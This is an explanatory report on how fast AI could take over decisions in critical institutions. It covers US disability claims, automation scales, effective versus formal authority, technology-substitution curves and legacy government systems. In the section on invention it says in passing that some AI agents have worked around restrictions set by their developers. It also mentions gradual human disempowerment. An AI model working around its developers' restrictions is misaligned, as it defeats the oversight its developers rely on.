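# How quickly AI could displace human decision-making in government, finance and infrastructure

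## What counts as a machine taking over a decision

A critical institution is a body whose failure would quickly harm many people, such as a tax agency, a central bank, a payment system, a grid operator or an army. People in these institutions decide who receives a pension, which payments a bank blocks and which targets a unit attacks. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of that work. Decision displacement means that a machine takes over the choice that settles an outcome, regardless of who signs for it. Replacing an agency's computers does not in itself displace any decisions, and a machine can take over a decision even in an agency that still runs software from the 1960s.

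Speed matters because institutions correct their mistakes slowly. Legislatures need time to rewrite a statute, courts need cases to rule on, and staff lose skills they don't use. A transfer of decisions to machines that takes forty years leaves time for corrections, but one that takes five may not. Speed is also relevant to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humanity could permanently lose influence as AI replaces people step by step.

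### The steps of a disability claim

Most official decisions are made in a series of smaller steps, and a machine can take over some of them while people keep the rest. Disability benefits in the United States are an example. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the federal disability programs, receives about 2.2 million claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), written by a task force on AI in those programs.

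To decide a disability claim, someone first has to gather the facts. A local Social Security Administration (SSA) office takes the application and passes it to a state office, which needs the claimant's medical records. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an agency official as saying that an electronic network now gives SSA complete records within seconds or minutes. The next step is to analyze the records. One person's file can exceed 1,000 pages, and about 80 percent of the records are unstructured. Some state examiners use a program called IMAGEN, which sorts the file and points them to key evidence.

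The examiner then decides whether to allow or deny the claim. Software affects this step mainly by changing the order in which claims are handled. A statistical model called Quick Disability Determination (Social Security Administration, 2024) uses application forms from millions of past claimants to find cases where approval is highly likely and the evidence is easy to get, and staff handle those cases first.

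Execution is the payment or the letter of refusal. Review is the last stage. A claimant whom the state office turns down can ask it to reconsider, then take the case to an administrative law judge, a federal official who holds hearings, and then to SSA's Appeals Council. A program called Insight checks the judges' draft opinions for weaknesses and inconsistencies.

Software therefore helps at most of these steps, but people still make the decisions. The Social Security Administration (SSA) credited its progress to examiners who cleared 13 percent more cases a week and judges who completed nearly 20 percent more a day, in *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026). SSA has automated much more of the work on claims for Medicare, the federal health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Its Straight Through Processing system takes those claims from application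 through adjudication and has handled more than 340,000 of them, according to GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization*.

### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can do into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A benefit claim also needs a fifth function, review. Designers can set a different level of automation for each function, so a system may fetch records with almost no human help but leave the decision entirely to an examiner.

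The levels form a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s. At level 1 the person does everything. SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, reproduces a version in which the computer recommends one course of action at level 4, carries it out at level 5 if the person approves, and gives the person a limited time to veto it at level 6. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10 the person has no part in the decision. Five arrangements along this scale divide control over a disability claim very differently.

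| Arrangement | Rough level | What happens to the claim | Whose choice settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | 2–4 | Software highlights evidence; the examiner weighs it and writes the determination | The examiner's, unless the highlights are all the examiner reads |
| AI drafts, a person signs | 5 | Software writes the determination; the examiner signs it | The examiner's, if the examiner would catch a wrong draft |
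| AI acts unless vetoed | 6 | The determination goes out after two days unless the examiner objects | The machine's, in every case that nobody opens in time |
| AI acts, people check samples | 7–8 | Software settles every claim; staff later re-examine one in fifty | The machine's in each case, though staff can change the system if the samples look bad |
| AI acts alone | 10 | Software settles and pays; only an appeal brings in a person | The machine's |

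Lawmakers who ask for a "human in the loop" want a person to approve the machine's output before it takes effect, so AI drafts and a person signs. Whether the machine has taken over the decision then depends on what the signer would have noticed, which an organization chart doesn't show. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An examiner who used to weigh evidence and now signs drafts is doing a proofreader's job, which takes different habits and perhaps different training.

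The scale also has a weakness, since it implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, proposed measuring the two separately, so that a system can score high on both. Fast delivery of medical records is a good example. The machine does more, and the examiner controls the outcome better than before because they now have the whole file.

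### Formal and effective authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how a person can hold the right to decide and still not decide. They separated formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real or effective authority, which is actual control over the option that wins. In their model a superior and a subordinate must pick one project or none. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*, and either can raise the odds only by spending effort. A superior who has the information picks her own favorite. A superior who lacks it approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because the proposal is on average better than doing nothing or choosing blind. Her expected payoff is

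*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is her gain from her favorite project, *α* is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favorite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The subordinate holds effective authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the right to decide never moves.

Rubber-stamping is thus sensible for a superior who knows little. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that make it more common, including overload, urgent decisions and authority divided among several superiors. Disability claims are a good example of overload. SSA still had 853,000 initial claims waiting in 2026, even after the number had fallen by more than 30 percent. The same reasoning applies when a machine takes the subordinate's place, even if the machine has no private motive, as long as its output sometimes differs from what the official would have chosen after studying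 the case.

Some officials lack even the formal right to override a program, so their involvement in a case is no evidence that a human decides it. In Australia, assessors interview older people who apply for subsidized care, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool then sets each person's funding class. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that the law gives assessors no power to replace the result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The health department defends standardization as a way to treat applicants consistently. That argument has some force, since the National Academy of Social Insurance found American disability judges whose grant rates ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

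The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the Australian tool as a rules-based algorithm, so the tool is also not AI in the current sense. People wrote down in advance how answers turn into funding classes, and their one large decision about the rule replaced many small decisions by assessors. Displacement goes further when a model derives its own pattern from past data, as Quick Disability Determination does, because nobody has written the rule.

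### An official who approves 99.5 percent

If an official can reject a machine's recommendations but approves 99.5 percent of them, the machine is not necessarily making the decisions. Aghion and Tirole's model shows why. In its simplest version, only two projects are worth anything. Let *α* be the chance that the official and the machine prefer the same one, and *E* the chance that the official has studied the case. She overrules the machine only when she has studied the case and disagrees, so the approval rate is 1 − *E*(1 − *α*). Very different officials can therefore have the same approval rate. The table gives three examples, each with 10,000 recommendations, and assumes that the files the officials read resemble the files they skip.

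| How the official works | Files read | Rejections | Approvals she would have refused after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file, agrees with 99.5 percent | 10,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Reads one file in 20, agrees with 90 percent | 500 | 50 | 950 |
| Reads one file in 100, agrees with half | 100 | 50 | 4,950 |

An official who approves claims on a machine's recommendation has effective authority only over the claims she reads. If she reads one file in a hundred, the machine decides nearly all the claims, even though her approval rate is the same as that of an official who reads every file. This is true even if the machine is right in every case she skips and her neglect does no harm.

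The model also simplifies how officials pay attention. An official can open a file, see the machine's recommendation and persuade herself that it is right, a tendency known as automation bias. To find out whether the official or the machine is making the decision, an agency has to learn what the official would have decided if the machine had recommended something else. It can insert deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the official rejects. It can also have officials decide a sample of cases before they see the machine's answer. Records of the time spent on each file help as well, because an official who spent two minutes on a 1,000-page file can't have read it all.

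Differences between officials also help show who is deciding. If a claimant's chances depend on which judge hears the case, the judges are clearly making the decisions. The Social Security Administration has made its judges more consistent, partly through data analytics, but some variation remains. If that variation disappeared after a drafting tool was introduced, either the judges would have come to share a standard or the tool would be making the decisions. Putting deliberate errors in the tool's drafts and checking whether judges correct them could show which had happened.

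### Four measures and what they miss

The simplest measure of displacement is the share of decisions that machines make. This measure weights all decisions equally, so a Medicare enrollment counts as much as a disputed disability claim, even if the claimant needs the benefit to pay rent. The share also depends on what counts as a single decision. An agency that splits one decision into ten automated checks and one human choice can report that machines make 10 of its 11 decisions.

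Weighting each decision by its stakes deals with the first problem, but somebody then has to choose the weights. Money is the obvious unit for a bank. It works poorly for aged care, where the result affects whether a person can go on living at home, and worse for an army. A weighted share can also hide errors that repeat, because a mistaken rule harms everyone it applies to rather than just the claimants a single mistaken examiner handles.

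The override rate, the share of machine outputs that people change, is easy to collect but can mislead. A low rate proves little, as the 99.5 percent case shows. The rate is automatically zero where the law bars overrides, as it does for Australia's aged-care assessors. Among people who challenged the tool's results there, Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 results and varied or set aside 132, which is 59 percent of those they ruled on. Another 215 applicants withdrew and 102 had no legal standing. The 59 percent is not an estimate of the tool's error rate, because people who seek review are more likely than others to have a bad result. It does show that reviewers may change many results even where the override rate is zero.

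People can review a machine's decision without having the power to change it. Guardian Australia (2025) reported plans to have a computer program generate disabled Australians' support plans, which staff would have no discretion to amend. People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* objected that the appeal tribunal could not change a plan, only send it back to the original decision-maker for reassessment. A successful appeal would then repeat the process. Barrett's opinion piece *AI in the NDIS* called an official with no power to correct the budget a witness, which seems fair if the reports are accurate.

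The last measure is the ability to revert, meaning whether people could take the decision back and how long that would take. *The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026) describes how this ability fades. Skilled staff move from doing the analysis to reviewing recommendations, newcomers learn the tool but not the reasoning behind it, and the people who remember that reasoning retire. Shabad's test is whether a senior leader, without documents or preparation, could defend the reasoning behind an important decision made three years earlier. The account rests more on experience than on data, but the mechanism is plausible. One drawback of the measure is that nobody knows for certain whether an institution can revert until it tries. The measure also misses institutions that could easily take a decision back but never do. Combining the override rate on planted errors with the ability to revert gives the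 most complete picture, because together they track who controls the outcome now and whether that could change.

### From invention to displacement

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates four processes that claims about the speed of AI often conflate. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or product development, turns a method into something an office can use. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. IMAGEN had reached adoption by 2025, but its diffusion was incomplete because only some state examiners used it.

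Invention has moved fastest. In late 2026, AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps and use other software to do it. Working alone or in large teams, they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make poor judgments about which findings matter, and some have worked around restrictions set by their developers. They can readily read a long medical file and draft a determination, so AI's limits are less and less of the reason an examiner still makes the decision.

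Displacement can come long after adoption or almost at once. *Super intelligence at Social Security*, a Social Security Administration web page that uses the agency's new name for AI, dates the agency's first use of AI to more than 20 years ago, and examiners still decide disability claims. Australian aged-care staff had already completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 when the rules changed. A Senate inquiry heard that they lost the power to override the assessment tool on 1 November 2025, under a new Aged Care Act, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

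## How long one technology takes to replace another

Researchers have measured how quickly new technologies replaced old ones in hundreds of cases, and that record is the obvious starting point for estimating how soon AI could take over decisions. Most cases involve things that are easy to count, such as tons of steel or miles of railway. The usual measure is substitution, the share of use that a new technology takes from an old one doing the same job.

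### The substitution curve

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, described the growth of that share with one short equation. They assumed that many advances replace one way of meeting a need with another, that the new way often ends up replacing the old one completely, and that the fractional rate of replacement is proportional to how much of the old is left, according to Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*. If *f* is the new technology's share and *b* is a constant, then

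*df*/*dt* = *bf*(1 − *f*).

The share grows slowly at the start, when *f* is small, and near the end, when 1 − *f* is small. It grows fastest at 50 percent, where it gains about five times as many percentage points a year as at 5 percent.

Dividing both sides by *f*(1 − *f*) and integrating gives

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *b*(*t* − *t*₀),

where *t*₀ is the year in which the new technology reaches half. The fraction *f*/(1 − *f*) is the ratio of new to old, and its logarithm rises in a straight line. That makes the model easy to check, because anyone can plot the logarithm against time and see whether the points fall on a line. Solving for *f* gives the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S.

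The takeover time, Δt, is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final share. At 10 percent the ratio of new to old is 1/9 and at 90 percent it is 9. The ratio has therefore grown 81-fold, and its logarithm has risen by ln 81, or about 4.39. Since the logarithm rises by *b* each year,

Δt = ln(81)/*b*.

A *b* of 0.22, for example, means a takeover time of 20 years.

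### Fisher and Pry's 17 cases

Fisher and Pry fitted their line to 17 substitutions, mostly in materials and household goods. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) lists the takeover times and midpoints. The last column below adds half the takeover time to the midpoint.

| New for old | Takeover time (years) | Year at 50 percent | Year at 90 percent, on the fitted line |
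|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 1985 |
| Synthetic for natural fibers | 58 | 1969 | 1998 |
| Plastic for natural leather | 57 | 1957 | 1986 |
| Margarine for butter | 56 | 1957 | 1985 |
| Electric-arc for open-hearth specialty steel | 47 | 1947 | 1971 |
| Water-based for oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 | 1989 |
| Open-hearth for Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | 1928 |
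| Sulfate for tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 | 1980 |
| Titanium for lead and zinc paint pigments | 26 | 1949 | 1962 |
| Plastic for hardwood floors | 25 | 1966 | 1979 |
| Plastic for other pleasure-boat hulls | 20 | 1966 | 1976 |
| Organic for inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 | 1956 |
| Synthetic for natural tire fibers | 17.5 | 1948 | 1957 |
| Plastic for metal in cars | 16 | 1981 | 1989 |
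| Basic-oxygen for open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 1973 |
| Detergent for soap, United States | 8.75 | 1951 | 1955 |
| Detergent for soap, Japan | 8.25 | 1962 | 1966 |

Fisher and Pry fitted lines to 17 cases of one technology replacing another. The median time for the new technology to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market was 26 years. The lines fit the data very well, but part of each was still a forecast when Fisher and Pry published them in 1971. Ten of the 17 lines reach 90 percent only after that year, and plastic was not forecast to overtake metal in cars until 1981.

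The method has also produced accurate forecasts. Peterka and Fleck report that Marchetti treated fuels as competing products and used data from before 1940 to predict oil's share of American energy use up to 1970 to within one percent. They also note that shares behave far more regularly than total output does, even for steel in the Soviet Union's planned economy. The main outlier was synthetic rubber, whose share departed from the trend line during the Second World War because of a large effort to speed up the switch, so a government can evidently change the pace of substitution when the need is urgent.

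Peterka, who wrote the economic half of the study, also tried to explain why *b* should hold steady. In the simplest version of this model, producers pay for new plants out of profits, and

*b* = (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/*α*,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the unit costs of the old and new methods and *α* is the investment needed for one more unit of yearly output. If a new process saves $10 a ton and a plant costs $100 per ton of yearly capacity, *b* is 0.1 and the takeover time is 44 years. Cutting the cost of the plant in half cuts the takeover time to 22. This explanation fits steel companies better than it fits a tax agency, which doesn't pay for its computers out of profits and has no competitor to lose customers to.

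### From horses to railways

Arnulf Grubler, a researcher at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, collected a much larger set of cases from the United States. *Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1997) reports a mean takeover time of 57.5 years for 117 cases he and his colleagues had studied themselves. Adding well-documented cases from other researchers brought the sample to 265 and lowered the mean to 41 years. The cases include energy, transport, farming, weapons and social changes such as the spread of literacy.

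The mean takeover times are a poor guide to a typical case. A few very slow changes, some lasting two or three centuries, raise the means and make the standard deviations (52.5 and 42 years) about as large as the means. The most common takeover times were between 15 and 30 years.

The times in Grubler's transport cases vary widely. Cars replaced horses on American roads with a takeover time of 12 years. The canal network took 31 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its greatest length, the railways 55 and surfaced roads 64. The last three figures measure a network's growth, not its share against a rival, so they require the more general form of the curve, in which *f* is the fraction of the final size.

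Much of the difference comes from how long the equipment lasts. A working horse and a car both last about ten to twelve years, so owners had to buy a replacement soon anyway. Catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, later also took 12 years to spread through the American fleet. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (Mercure, 2013) uses this idea to derive the speed of substitution from the lifetimes of machines and the rate at which industry can produce new ones.

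Larger networks also take longer to build, though perhaps not by as much as one would expect. At its greatest length, the road network was about a hundred times as long as the canal network, but it took only about twice as long to build.

A new technology also can't take over until the other systems it depends on are ready. Grubler estimated that the United States could in principle replace its whole car fleet with zero-emission vehicles in two to three decades, since owners would scrap 99 percent of the existing cars by then anyway, but that the energy supply for the new cars would take longer. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) studied ten new generations of the machines that print circuits onto computer chips, covering 1972 to 2009. Every generation performed better than its predecessor, and customers were well informed and eager to buy, yet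 some generations took over quickly, others slowly and some never did. Adner and Kapoor attribute the differences to how much else had to be ready before customers could benefit from the new machine and how much the old one could still be improved.

Organizational change is slower still. Grubler expects the fastest spread for small improvements and the slowest for combinations of technologies that need new institutions. A well-known example of the slow kind is the electrification of factories, which forced owners to rearrange production. Some practices spread slowly even though they need little equipment. Britain introduced the postage stamp in 1840, and a sample of 37 other countries took close to fifty years to copy it. The first American state made schooling compulsory in 1847, and the last in 1927. By contrast, English farm workers did not have to wait for a new law or for old equipment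 to wear out before attacking threshing machines in 1830, and the attacks went from 10 to 90 percent of their final number in 13 days.

### Whether new technologies now arrive sooner

Economists who compare countries usually measure the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, rather than the time it takes to replace an older technology. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. In related work, Comin and Hobijn found that diffusion had sped up markedly since the Second World War, which they credited to countries becoming more alike in education, type of government, openness to trade and use of earlier technologies.

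Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the analysis to 31 technologies, including solar power, electric cars and mobile networks. They found an average lag of 41 years overall, falling from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Averages for single technologies range from over a century for spinning machinery to 2 years for 4G mobile networks, with personal computers at 14 years and the internet at 6.

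There are good reasons to doubt that the decline is as steep as these figures suggest. The only technologies in the data from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and for these the study counts the people who live within reach of a signal rather than those who use it. Recent lags are also short partly because the data end in 2023. 4G came into commercial use in 2009, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and late adopters are not in the sample yet. Technologies that need more equipment look slower, with average lags of 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Those two figures depend heavily on the choice of starting date. The study dates the electric car, for example, from a 1973 prototype.

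A technology can arrive sooner without taking over faster. Grubler doubted that any single technology spreads faster than it would have in the past, other things being equal, and suggested that society seems to change faster because many more technologies are spreading at once. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that rich and poor countries have come to adopt technologies at closer to the same time, but differ more in how widely they use them. The evidence that technologies arrive sooner is therefore fairly strong, at least since 1945, but the evidence that they then take over faster is weak.

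### Starting from a 5 percent share

Suppose a new technology has 5 percent of its market and will eventually take all of it. The ratio of new to old is 1/19. For the new technology to reach half the market, that ratio has to grow 19-fold, which takes ln(19)/*b* years, or 0.67 times Δt. For it to reach 90 percent, the ratio has to grow 171-fold, which takes 1.17 times Δt.

| Takeover time | Where the figure comes from | Years until 50 percent | Years until 90 percent |
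|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | Cars for horses | 8 | 14 |
| 20 years | Within Grubler's most common range | 13 | 23 |
| 41 years | Mean of Grubler's 265 cases | 27 | 48 |

The last users take a long time to switch. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds another 0.55 times the takeover time (Δt), or 11 years when Δt is 20 years. The takeover time also doesn't show which users are in the last tenth. If they are mostly critical institutions, most of an economy could have switched to the new technology when its tax agency has barely begun.

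### How far to trust the arithmetic

The table assumes that the new technology replaces the old one, but Grubler writes that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of technologies that never spread. In the nineteenth century, American inventors registered more than a thousand patents on devices to stop sparks from steam locomotives from starting fires. None solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. A sample of takeover times leaves out such failures, so it can show how long a successful replacement takes but not how likely success is.

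The final share is also unknown in advance. With a takeover time of 20 years, the 5 percent technology in the earlier example reaches half the market in 13 years if it will eventually hold all of it. If its ceiling is 50 percent, it has 25 percent of the market in ten years and 45 percent in twenty, and it never reaches half. If its ceiling is 10 percent, its growth has already peaked.

Early data can't show which of these is right. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that the early part of an S-shaped curve contains almost no information about what will eventually slow the growth, though it contains plenty about the growth rate. They construct curves that grow exponentially until they reach half of their ceilings. Below that point, even unlimited, perfect data would not show whether the ceiling was low or high. The early users of a technology may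 also differ from everyone else, in which case their behavior is no guide to the majority's.

Forecasters have made this mistake many times, usually by placing the turning point too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

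Small errors in the data also matter, even if the ceiling is known. Suppose surveys two years apart show 4 and then 6 percent of offices using a new tool, which implies a takeover time of about 21 years. If each survey is off by half a percentage point, the true shares could be 3.5 and 6.5 percent, which implies 13.5 years, or 4.5 and 5.5 percent, which implies 42 years. These estimates span nearly the whole range in the table.

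Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the data, such as a ceiling set by the nature of the problem. Mercure similarly gets the speed of replacement from the lifetimes of machines, without needing a fitted curve. Mercure notes that fitting a curve requires data from beyond its midpoint, by which time a forecast is much less useful.

The forecast probably depends most on which earlier technology AI is compared to. Someone who thinks AI resembles the car will expect it to go from 5 percent to half in 8 years, while someone who compares it to the railways will expect that to take 37. Neither comparison is obviously wrong. AI software that runs on an agency's existing computers can be adopted without waiting for old equipment to wear out, which favors the shorter figure. An agency that has to rebuild its records, retrain its staff and get a new law passed is closer to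 the railways. Mercure also relays a criticism by the transitions researcher Frank Geels that the case of the horse and the car leaves out electric trams and bicycles, which influenced the car's rise.

### What equipment curves show about decisions

All of these curves count machines, output or users, so they don't show who makes the decisions. The software that sorts disability files could reach 100 percent adoption while examiners still decided every claim. A curve for Australia's aged-care tool would not have shown when assessors lost the power to override it.

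One reason for the mismatch is that the models treat adoption as yes-or-no and the technology as fixed, as Dattee and colleagues point out. An office that uses AI to tidy up letters counts the same as one that lets it refuse claims, and an office can move from the first use to the second when its supplier releases a better model. The displacement of human decisions depends mostly on how intensively offices use AI, and Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow the logistic curve once researchers measure intensity of use.

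The curve is also smooth because millions of drivers gave up their horses one at a time, and their separate choices added up to a regular pattern. But a country usually has one national tax agency and one central bank. If such an institution hands a whole class of decisions to a machine, the machine's share of those decisions can go from zero to nearly 100 percent in a day, after years of no apparent change. Averaging over many countries might restore the S-shape, but it wouldn't help anyone predict when a particular agency will switch.

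Equipment curves are still useful where a decision depends on new equipment. A grid operator must install meters and software-controlled switches before software can balance local power flows, so the handover takes at least as long as the installation. Where the equipment is already in place, the history of automated trading and lending, in which software took over the decisions themselves, is a better guide than the history of steel.

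## Why old computer systems and weapons stay in service

Many critical institutions still use equipment that most offices gave up decades ago. These outdated systems, called legacy systems, stay in use because the institutions depend on them. Many of the largest run on mainframes, central computers that handle huge numbers of transactions, and their programs are written in COBOL, a business language from 1959. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* repeats an IBM figure that COBOL supports more than 40 percent of online banking systems. IBM sells mainframes, so it has some reason to prefer a high estimate, but government auditors also find COBOL in core tax and benefit systems.

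### What keeps an old system running

A program that has run for fifty years usually contains rules that exist nowhere else. For example, a legislature might change a benefit formula, and a programmer might add an exception for existing recipients. Thirty years later, nobody can find the programmer or a memo explaining the exception. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* says that this institutional knowledge survives only in the code, and that understanding the code is the most expensive step in replacing it.

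Old systems also stay in service because other systems depend on them. Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, attributes COBOL's survival to the business rules, data links and proven transaction processing around the code. A bank's ledger may send files in a fixed format every night to card networks, regulators and the tax agency. A new ledger has to produce the same files, or the recipients have to change their own systems on the day the bank switches.

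The risk of replacing an old system can outweigh the savings. Suppose an old system costs $20 million a year more to run than its replacement would, and the agency expects to use the replacement for 15 years. Ignoring interest, the agency would save $300 million in running costs. If the project costs $200 million and has a 20 percent chance of a failure that does $600 million of damage, its expected cost is $320 million, so the agency does better to keep the old system. A failed switch does much more damage at a critical institution such as a pension agency, where it can leave millions of people without rent money, than at a shop that loses a few days' sales.

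The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has recorded failures that give managers reason to worry about replacing old systems. According to GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) failed in 2018 to update the systems that pilots and controllers use to talk to each other, and it expects to finish its next attempt in 2035. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried and failed three times between 2001 and 2018 to replace its health records system, then paused a fourth attempt in 2023. When the Department of Education launched a new student aid form in 2023, errors affected about 30 percent of applications. GAO looks for troubled projects, so these cases overstate the usual failure rate, but a manager could still reasonably assume a 20 percent chance of failure.

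Where a failure could kill people, a new system also needs a safety regulator's approval. Airliner software, for example, usually has to meet the DO-178C standard. For code whose failure could bring down an aircraft, tests must show that each condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. Developers who change the code have to repeat part of that work, so an approved old program has a large advantage over a better but uncertified one.

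Budgets also favor the old system. Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, but replacing a system can take ten years. Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it on running and maintaining existing systems. The State Department began replacing its passport and visa systems in 2018, then lost part of the funding when the pandemic reduced applications and therefore fee revenue. For some Veterans Affairs systems, a replacement may cost more than continued maintenance, according to a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Walsh 2023, *Information Technology*).

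The people who understand the old systems are retiring. Walsh told Congress that the Social Security Administration (SSA) had brought back retired staff to maintain its COBOL code, and that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was short of staff who knew the languages used in its main tax systems. The shortage put tax processing at risk. It also delayed the replacement of those systems, because programmers can't safely replace code they don't understand.

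### The federal systems most in need of replacement

In June 2019 GAO named ten critical federal systems that most needed modernization. Agencies had finished modernizing three of them by February 2025, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025) reports that the three belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to need another decade for its system, and Homeland Security had no completion date.

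If agencies continued at that pace, they would finish half the list after 11 years and 90 percent after 37. This calculation assumes that each remaining system has the same chance of being completed every year, and ten systems are too few for a precise estimate. The agencies were more hopeful and expected to finish four more within a few years.

GAO's 2025 list has eleven systems, with a median age of 41 years. Seven have known security flaws.

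| Agency | Age in years | Outdated programming language | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | No plan |
| Treasury | 59 | Yes | No complete schedule |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | No complete schedule |
| Treasury | 51 | Yes | No complete schedule |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | December 2028 |
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | 2031 |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | 2030 |
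| Commerce | 30 | No | No complete schedule |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | No plan |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | August 2027 |

GAO chose these from 69 systems that agencies had nominated as their worst, so the typical federal system is probably younger. Only three of the eleven had plans that covered the milestones, the work and what would happen to the old system. In GAO's podcast interview *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Walsh warned that an agency without a plan for switching off the old system could end up maintaining two.

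### The Individual Master File

The Individual Master File, which dates from the early 1960s, is the IRS's main record of what each American taxpayer owes and has paid. Walsh testified that because of the file's age, staff can't see a taxpayer's account in real time, and the file doesn't give them some of the information that would help them fight fraud and identity theft.

The IRS has been trying to replace the file since about 2000. Its first new database took over millions of the simpler returns, but the agency dropped that plan around 2009 and started another. In 2012 it moved the file from weekly to daily updates and began copying the results into a modern database that other programs could read. This is wrapping, or adding new software on top of a legacy system without replacing it. Wrapping gave the IRS some of the benefits of a new system early, which probably made finishing the replacement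 seem less urgent.

The replacement also competes for programmers who know the old file, because they have to update it for changes in tax law before each filing season, a deadline the IRS can't move. In January 2023, GAO reported that the IRS had suspended six modernization projects, including two essential to replacing the file, and reassigned their staff to higher-priority work. The suspensions left the IRS without a schedule for meeting its 2030 completion target. Three months later, officials set a new target of fiscal year 2028, which depended on additional funding. GAO's 2025 list includes two Treasury systems that it doesn't name, neither of which had a complete set of milestones.

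### TSB's switch in 2018

The IRS has reason to fear what happened at the British bank TSB. TSB had split from Lloyds, a much larger bank, but was still renting Lloyds's computer systems when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015. Sabadell wanted TSB to use a version of its own platform. Over one weekend in April 2018, TSB moved the accounts of about 5.2 million customers to the new platform.

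TSB's data arrived largely intact, but the platform failed once customers began to use it. Many couldn't log in, and some could see other people's accounts. The bank needed until December to return to normal. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and British regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated the failure for TSB's board, criticized the decision to move nearly everything in one step. It also found that the bank had run some of its most important load tests on only one of its two data centers. TSB could have moved customers in small groups and stopped when the first group had trouble, but it would have had to run the old and new systems side by side for months, paying for both and keeping their records consistent.

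### Bombers, floppy disks and drones

Weapons can stay in service even longer than tax systems. The US Air Force received its last B-52 bomber in 1962 and plans to fly the aircraft, with new engines and radar, into the 2050s, when the youngest airframes will be about 90 years old. The B-52 has lasted partly because it can launch long-range missiles from far outside enemy defenses, so the Air Force can improve the missiles and keep the plane.

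Nuclear command systems have changed slowly for a different reason, which is that equipment isolated from the internet is hard to attack remotely. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which helps send orders to American nuclear forces, dates from the 1970s and still used eight-inch floppy disks in 2016. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019 but kept the rest of the system. Walsh thinks few hackers would bother to learn 1980s technology, but that a determined state would.

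New weapons also take a long time to arrive. In 2025 GAO put the average time from the start of a major American weapons program to its first usable capability at almost 12 years. At that pace, a program that starts in late 2026 would deliver in 2038, probably with computers its designers chose years earlier.

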